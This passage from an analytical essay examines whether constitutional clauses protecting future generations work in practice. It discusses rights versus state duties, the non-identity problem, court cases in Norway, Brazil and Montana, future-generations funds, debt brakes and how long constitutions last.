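She also argues that a legal right needs an existing holder who can claim something from someone else. If everyone who will ever live had rights now, almost any law would violate somebody's. She thinks state duties make such rights unnecessary. Anyone born under the Basic Law in 2150 will have its rights then, and until then the state must preserve the conditions in which people can use them.

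Pinto e Netto warns against reading more into court decisions than they contain. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Supreme Court of the Philippines allowed minors to sue for themselves and for future generations. Many writers treat the case as recognizing unborn people's rights, but she reads it as a decision about the standing of living minors. Some scholars also cite the Dutch *Urgenda* judgment of 2019 as support for the rights of future citizens, although the judges relied on the danger to people already alive.

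Her argument about existing holders is stronger than her argument about indeterminacy. A state duty towards future generations has the same uncertain beneficiaries as a right would. The German court was still able to apply such a duty by using a temperature limit that matters to almost anyone, and a right to a habitable climate could work the same way.

A right can also matter before it exists. If a company buries drums of poison that will leak in 80 years, a child who drinks the water then will have a right to health, and the company will have caused its violation. The philosopher Axel Gosseries, whom Pinto e Netto quotes, similarly holds that people have rights only once they exist, but that those living today should already take these later rights into account. In practice this is close to her own position, since under both views people have duties today even though future people do not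 yet have rights.

Others defend the language of rights by pointing to what it achieves. The legal scholar Stephen Humphreys had argued that talk of future generations distracts from injustice among people alive today. In a 2023 reply, *In Defence of Future Generations*, Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, Ayan Garg and Shubhangi Agarwalla say that concern for future generations "can bring about tangible positive effects". In passages that Pinto e Netto quotes, they credit *Oposa* with inspiring courts around the world and describe the rights of future generations as a powerful device for obtaining urgent action when governments fail to act. This answers the charge of distraction well, but it does not show that an unborn person can hold a right, and a lawyer could often get the same action by relying on living children. Peter Lawrence's separate reply to Humphreys is titled *International Law Must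 Respond to the Reality of Future Generations*. That reality is difficult to deny, because there will almost certainly be people in 2150, even though no one can name them, and present emissions will affect them.

State duties are probably not enough as they stand. The German court remarked that Article 20a "would obviously have greater impact" if individuals could enforce it. Parliament could fix this without giving rights to the unborn, for instance by letting associations or an ombudsman sue to enforce the state's duty. Much of the practical disagreement is therefore about who may bring a case.

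### The non-identity problem

The non-identity problem is a philosophical puzzle about whether present policies can harm people in the distant future at all. Derek Parfit gave the best-known account of it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Which people are born depends on exactly when their parents conceive them, which in turn depends on countless details of the parents' lives. Whether Germany phases out fossil fuels quickly or slowly affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a century or so, hardly anyone alive would have existed under the other policy.

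Anna, a hypothetical person born in 2130 after the slow phase-out, lives in a hotter and poorer country. Her life is difficult but worth living. She would never have been born under the quick phase-out, so the slow one has not made her worse off. If violating a person's rights means making her worse off, the slow phase-out has not violated Anna's. Most people still believe it would be wrong, and the problem is to explain why.

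One solution is to drop the comparison. If Anna has a right to safe drinking water, contaminated water violates it, whether or not she would have existed in a country with clean rivers. Constitutional rights often set minimum standards of this kind. Critics find it odd that Anna could complain about a policy to which she owes her existence, especially if she is glad to be alive. Another solution is to accept that a policy can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular. The state would then have a duty to leave good conditions for whoever lives in 2130. Article 20a fits this solution well, which lends some support to those who prefer duties to rights.

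The German complainants did not face this problem. They were already alive, so no emissions target could affect whether they came to exist, and the court could compare how free they would be under different targets.

### Beyond the lifetimes of living people

Generations overlap, so relying on living claimants is less limiting than it may seem. A child born in 2021 may live past 2100, and by then younger people will be able to complain about threats to the following century. This works as long as each new group of claimants can still correct the problem.

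It does not work for damage that becomes unavoidable long before it occurs. The German court cited findings that warming of around 1.5 to 2°C could trigger ice loss in Greenland and Antarctica that would raise sea levels by several metres over hundreds to thousands of years. People alive today may cause this loss, but most of it would happen after they die. By the time the residents of flooded cities could sue, no court would be able to reverse it.

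The argument from later freedom also works only if the burden will fall on the claimants themselves. A badly built nuclear waste store that starts to leak in 500 years will not restrict the freedom of anyone now living. Article 20a covers such a case, but individuals cannot bring a claim based on it alone. A state government or a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can ask the court to review a statute without claiming that it violates their own rights. But they are elected politicians, with the same short-term incentives that Article 20a is supposed to counteract.

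## What constitutional protections have achieved in practice

In October 2023, France's Constitutional Council reviewed the law on burying long-lived radioactive waste deep underground, which residents and environmental associations had challenged under the Charter for the Environment. The Council held that when parliament adopts a measure that could do serious and lasting harm to the environment, it must make sure that future generations can still meet their own needs. It upheld the law, partly because the burial must stay reversible for at least a century. Averchenkova and colleagues cite the decision as an example of a court using a constitutional clause to guide long-term planning, but the state did not have to change its plans.

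### Norway's Article 112

Norway's clause looks stronger. Besides protecting later generations, Article 112 gives everyone a right to a healthy environment and obliges the authorities to take measures to secure it. In 2016 the government awarded ten licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea, and Greenpeace Nordic and Young Friends of the Earth sued. As Araújo and Koessler report on Verfassungsblog, two lower courts held that individuals can assert Article 112 in court but left the licences in force.

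Norway's Supreme Court did the same on 22 December 2020. According to its summary of the case, *Judgment in the "climate lawsuit"*, people may invoke Article 112 directly on environmental questions that the Storting, Norway's parliament, has not considered. Once the Storting has considered a matter, the article works only as a "safety valve". A court can then set the decision aside only if the Storting has grossly neglected its duties, which is a "very high" threshold. In a passage reproduced in slides for EUFJE, a forum of European environmental judges, the court explained that such decisions involve a political balancing of interests and should be left to elected bodies.

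InforMEA, a database of environmental law, records that eleven of the fifteen judges upheld the licences. The other four accepted the majority's reading of Article 112 but objected to how the state had assessed the environmental impact. The majority also said that the authorities must refuse a company's application to produce oil if production would be incompatible with Article 112 at the time of the application. Hans Fredrik Marthinussen, a law professor in Bergen, therefore went a little too far when he told NewsInEnglish.no (2020) that the court had in effect declared the article "dead".

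The two organisations and six young Norwegians then took the case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which decided *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* on 28 October 2025. The court found that the organisations had standing but that the six individuals did not qualify as victims. It held that before a state authorises petroleum production, it must assess the climate effects in good faith and with the best available science. Norway had put off much of that assessment, including the emissions from burning exported oil and gas, until companies submitted their plans for developing a field. The court accepted the delay because the state could still make up for the gaps at that stage. *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg* (Heri and Jamali, 2025) notes that the judges were unanimous and also rejected claims about discrimination, climate anxiety and Indigenous rights.

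The companies returned all the licences after finding no exploitable reserves, according to an AFP report summarised in Particle.news' *European Court Unanimously Backs Norway in Youth Climate Case Over Arctic Oil*. National policy has hardly changed. Norway still plans to produce oil and gas for decades, according to Offshore Engineer's *Europe's Top Rights Court Backs Norway in Climate Case Over Arctic Oil* (2025). Figures in the Strasbourg judgment show that Norway's total greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 were 12.4 per cent below their 1990 level, while those from oil and gas extraction were 34 per cent above it. Neither figure includes the much larger emissions from burning Norway's exported oil and gas abroad.

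Campaigners have had more success with procedural challenges. In January 2024 the Oslo District Court held that the government's approvals of three North Sea fields were invalid because nobody had assessed the emissions from burning their oil and gas. The ruling rested mainly on the rules for impact assessments, many of which come from European Union law. Breidablikk, one of the three fields, kept producing while the state appealed.

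### Deforestation in Brazil

Brazil's 1988 constitution obliges the government and the public to preserve the environment for present and future generations. In 2020 seven political parties asked the Federal Supreme Court to act against what they saw as the executive's dismantling of environmental protection in the Amazon. Justice Cármen Lúcia, who was in charge of the case, voted in 2022 to give the government 60 days to produce a plan against deforestation. Her opinion referred several times to the rights of future generations. Another justice, whom President Jair Bolsonaro had recently appointed, then asked for more time, which suspended the case. Araújo and Koessler expected the rest of the court to agree with Cármen Lúcia.

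By the time the court ruled in March 2024, Brazil had a new president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who had revived the official plan against deforestation. The majority therefore declined to declare a general state of unconstitutionality. It ordered the government to carry out that plan, which meant cutting deforestation in the Amazon to 3,925 square kilometres a year by 2027 and ending illegal clearing by 2030. It also ordered the government to strengthen the environmental agencies and report on its progress.

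Brazil's space research institute measured 13,038 square kilometres of clearing in the year to July 2021, 9,064 in the year to July 2023 and 5,796 in the year to July 2025. More than half of the decline came before August 2023, at least seven months before the court ruled. The election explains the decline much better than the judgment. The order would matter more under a president who wanted to drop the plan, because dropping it would mean defying the Supreme Court.

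### Held v. Montana

The US state of Montana has had a constitutional duty since 1972 to maintain "a clean and healthful environment in Montana for present and future generations". Its Supreme Court held in 1999 that people can rely on this protection before any damage has occurred. Sixteen children and young adults used this duty to challenge a state law that barred officials from considering greenhouse gas emissions when reviewing the environmental effects of projects such as coal mines and power plants. They won at trial in August 2023, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the judgment six to one in December 2024.

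The order struck down the ban but did not require Montana to cut emissions or refuse any permit, and no fall in emissions can be traced to it. In 2025 the legislature rewrote the statute to limit the review largely to a project's direct emissions, excluding those from fuel burned elsewhere, and to bar officials from refusing a permit based on the review's findings.

Even so, the wording of the clause probably made a difference. In a similar case in Washington State, whose constitution has no environmental right, young claimants lost because the judges thought the matter belonged to the other branches of government. *Litigating for the Future* (Koistinen, 2025) reports that the appeal court said the law's long neglect of later generations had almost certainly caused the present predicament. A comparison of two states is weak evidence, and Koistinen finds that courts around the world respond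 to such claims very differently.

### Hungary's commissioner

Hungary's parliament created a Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations by statute in 2007, and the first commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, took office in 2008. He was independent of the other ombudsmen. He could investigate complaints, comment on bills, call on polluters to stop, go to court if they refused, and seek the suspension of official decisions that threatened serious environmental damage.

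Hungary's 2011 reform gave the office constitutional status but weakened it. The reform merged the office into that of a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, with a deputy responsible for future generations. The deputy can still investigate with the commissioner, issue opinions and propose a case for the Constitutional Court, but the commissioner decides whether to bring one and must explain a refusal to parliament. The deputy can no longer act directly against polluters. Groppi (2023), in *Sustainability and Constitutions*, points out that the earlier office rested on legislation, while Article 30 of the 2011 constitution covers its successor.

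Constitutional status may still have some value. International IDEA's *Constitutionalizing Institutions for a Safer Environment* argues that it raises an institution's public profile, and describes the Hungarian deputy as a mediator between society and politicians. But the clearest success in Hungary came from a constitutional duty, in a case brought by the president rather than the deputy. In 2018 President János Áder sent the Constitutional Court a bill that would have let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit. The court held the bill unconstitutional because the state must preserve groundwater for future generations.

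Tunisia's 2014 constitution went further by providing for an independent authority for sustainable development and the rights of future generations, which would have advised on bills and development programmes. Groppi reports that no law ever set it up, and that the constitution President Kais Saied introduced in 2022 dropped it. A duty to consult a body has little effect if parliament can decline to create the body.

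Offices established by ordinary law have lasted elsewhere. A 2015 statute created Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, and the office still exists. Belderbos cites a 2022 review that found the law an overall success, but the commissioner's own office wrote that review, so it is weak evidence.

### Funds that exist and funds that do not

In the Hear This Idea interview, Winter named Nigeria and South Sudan as countries that had put funds for future generations in their constitutions but never created them. He is right about South Sudan, but Nigeria's fund exists and is not in its constitution. It was created under a 2011 Act of Parliament, according to the *Development Impact Report 2021* from NSIA, the authority that runs the fund. NSIA began investing in 2013 with $1 billion, according to IFSWF's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment*. The News Nigeria's *Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2014)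 reports that about $400 million of that went to the Future Generations Fund. It also describes a lawsuit in which Nigeria's 36 state governments argued that the arrangement violated the constitution's rules on sharing revenue.

Winter probably confused Nigeria with Niger. He took his examples from Araújo and Koessler, whose post discusses Niger, and Niger's 2010 constitution did call for such a fund.

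A 2013 law assigned 10 per cent of the South Sudanese government's net oil revenue to a Future Generation Fund and another 15 per cent to a stabilisation account for years of low income. The law banned withdrawals from the Future Generation Fund for five years and then capped them at a tenth of the balance a year. *South Sudan's Petroleum Revenue Mismanagement and the Emerging Debt Crisis* (Anyak, 2025) finds that neither fund ever operated, and Averchenkova and colleagues say they were still not fully operational in 2026. Meanwhile, the government borrowed against future oil deliveries. In January 2024 an arbitration tribunal awarded Qatar National Bank just over $1 billion in unpaid debt, and in May 2025 a London court ordered the government to pay another lender $657 million.

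South Sudan's constitution named the Future Generation Fund and its source of money, but this was not enough to get a bank account opened and filled. Anyak overstates the consequences in regarding the country's debt crisis as the inevitable result of ignoring the 2013 law. Civil war broke out five months after parliament passed it, and the fund's limits on withdrawals would have made it a poor emergency reserve. The stabilisation account would have helped more.

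Alaska's Permanent Fund shows that a constitutional fund can work. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into the fund, whose principal the legislature may invest but not spend. The fund held around 80 billion dollars in 2025. Since 1982 Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from the earnings, which gives current voters a reason to defend the fund. Norway's much larger oil fund relies on ordinary legislation and broad political consensus.

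### Germany's debt brake

In 2009 Germany amended its constitution to add the debt brake, which limits federal borrowing in normal times. Supporters justified it partly as fairness to later generations, who would otherwise have to repay money that earlier voters had spent. Public debt fell from about 80 per cent of output in 2010 to about 60 per cent in 2019. Low interest rates and steady growth would have lowered the ratio even without the rule, so the fall does not show how much the rule contributed.

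The evidence from Switzerland is better. Averchenkova and colleagues report that 85 per cent of Swiss voters approved a similar rule in 2001. Christoph Pfeil and Lars Feld compared Switzerland with a weighted mix of other countries whose public finances had followed a similar path before the rule took effect in 2003. After that, the Swiss budget balance became markedly better than the mix's, which suggests that the rule had an effect. But the method cannot rule out that Swiss voters had already become thriftier and would have cut deficits anyway.

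Germany's debt rule constrained governments that lacked a two-thirds majority. In November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the transfer of 60 billion euros of unused pandemic borrowing to a fund for climate and energy projects. Two protections of the future conflicted in this case, because enforcing the debt rule removed money that would have reduced emissions. Disputes over how to fill the budget gap helped break up the governing coalition a year later.

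In March 2025 Germany changed its constitutional limit on government borrowing within weeks. The amendment exempted spending on defence and related security above 1 per cent of GDP, let the federal states borrow a little, and allowed a special fund of 500 billion euros for infrastructure and climate neutrality. The Bundestag approved it by 512 votes to 206, with 489 needed for a two-thirds majority, and the Bundesrat approved it with 53 of its 69 votes.

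Germany had elected a new Bundestag on 23 February, in which the Alternative for Germany and the Left Party together held 216 of 630 seats, just over the third needed to block a constitutional amendment. The Left Party wanted looser borrowing rules but opposed the exemption for defence. The outgoing Bundestag therefore passed the amendment a week before the new one first sat. The borrowing rule had stopped one government from moving 60 billion euros, but the parties backing a 500 billion euro plan were able to change it because they still had enough seats.

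Critics of strict limits think the looser rule serves the future better. Averchenkova and colleagues describe two of their arguments, that debt rules can force a government to cut spending or raise taxes in a recession and that they can discourage investment whose benefits come late. If a bridge lasts 80 years, it is reasonable for people who cross it in 2080 to pay part of the cost, and borrowing makes that possible. This defence depends on how the government spends the money. The German Council of Economic Experts warned in 2025 that the government was using part of the new fund for things it would otherwise have paid for from the regular budget. Later taxpayers would then inherit that part of the debt without any additional infrastructure.

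### How long constitutions last

A clause can be lost through a two-thirds vote in parliament or because the whole constitution ends. Winter gave the average lifespan of a constitution as 16 years. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), the standard study, by the political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, puts the average since 1789 at 17, close to the 19 years after which Jefferson wanted constitutions to expire. By its estimates, half of all constitutions end by the age of 18, and only 19 per cent reach 50.

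These numbers are discouraging for plans that span centuries. If the constitutions that reach 50 faced the same odds over the next 50 years, about 4 per cent of all constitutions (0.19 × 0.19) would reach 100. The true figure may be higher, since old constitutions in stable democracies, such as Norway's from 1814, seem safer than new ones. But most clauses on future generations are in constitutions written since 1990, many of them in countries that had already replaced several constitutions.

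Niger's 2010 constitution called for a fund for future generations. Amending the constitution took a four-fifths vote of the assembly, according to IndexMundi's *Niger Constitution*, a stricter requirement than Germany's. In July 2023 soldiers announced a coup and the dissolution of the constitution, according to a ConstitutionNet headline. That ended the provision for the fund after less than 13 years.

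Elkins and colleagues also found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are reasonably easy to amend, because people can then adapt them instead of replacing them. This complicates the case for entrenchment, since making a clause very hard to remove may protect it from the next parliament while also slightly increasing the pressure to replace the whole constitution. But a clause can outlive its constitution if the drafters of the next one copy it, and drafters now have many environmental clauses to copy.

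### Comparisons between countries

Single cases cannot show whether constitutional text improves outcomes in general. *Do Constitutions Matter?* (2016), by Chris Jeffords and Lanse Minkler, compares the presence and legal strength of environmental rights in countries' constitutions with the countries' scores on the Environmental Performance Index, which combines measures such as air quality and habitat protection. After allowing for income, the rule of law and population density, it finds that countries with such rights scored higher.

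A public that cares about nature may demand both a constitutional right and cleaner rivers, so the two could occur together without the right causing the improvement. Jeffords and Minkler used instrumental variables to deal with this. The method relies on a factor that makes a country more likely to adopt the right but has no other connection with its environment, and uses only the differences in rights that this factor explains. Their result is evidence of an effect if no other connection exists, which is hard to establish for anything as deeply rooted as a country's legal history. They also studied environmental rights in general, many of which do not mention future generations.

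David Boyd's *The Environmental Rights Revolution* (2012) found that 78 of 92 countries with a constitutional right to a healthy environment strengthened their environmental legislation after adopting it. Environmental law was expanding almost everywhere in those decades, so some of these countries would have passed the same laws without the right.

Bhutan's constitution requires 60 per cent forest cover. Averchenkova and colleagues report cover of about 71 per cent, which they credit to sustained political will. But cover was already well over 60 per cent when the constitution took effect in 2008, so the clause would be properly tested only if cover fell close to that limit and somebody wanted to clear more forest.

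*How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), by Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg, offers a possible explanation of why some rights are more effective than others. It finds that rights exercised through organisations, such as the right to form trade unions or political parties, tend to be more effective than rights people hold individually, because an organisation has the means and motive to defend them. Unborn people cannot organise, but Greenpeace and a youth association acted on their behalf in Norway, as did opposition parties in Brazil.

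### Risks the clauses leave out

None of these cases concerned a threat to humanity's survival other than climate change. Clauses on future generations mostly cover the environment, resources, values and public finance, and Groppi's search for the words "sustainability" and "sustainable" shows a similar focus. Of the 67 constitutions that use them, 62 do so in connection with the environment or natural resources, and four of the other five refer only to economic and financial sustainability.

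A few provisions reach further without mentioning future generations. Austria adopted a constitutional law in 1999 that bans nuclear weapons and nuclear power stations from its territory. Section 58 of Thailand's 2017 constitution requires the state to study the effects and hold a public hearing before it carries out or permits any undertaking that may severely affect health or "any other essential interests of the people". This wording would seem to cover a laboratory that planned to modify dangerous viruses. The duty resembles the one that Norwegian campaigners have used with some success against oil fields. A government could still approve the laboratory after doing the study and hearing the objections.
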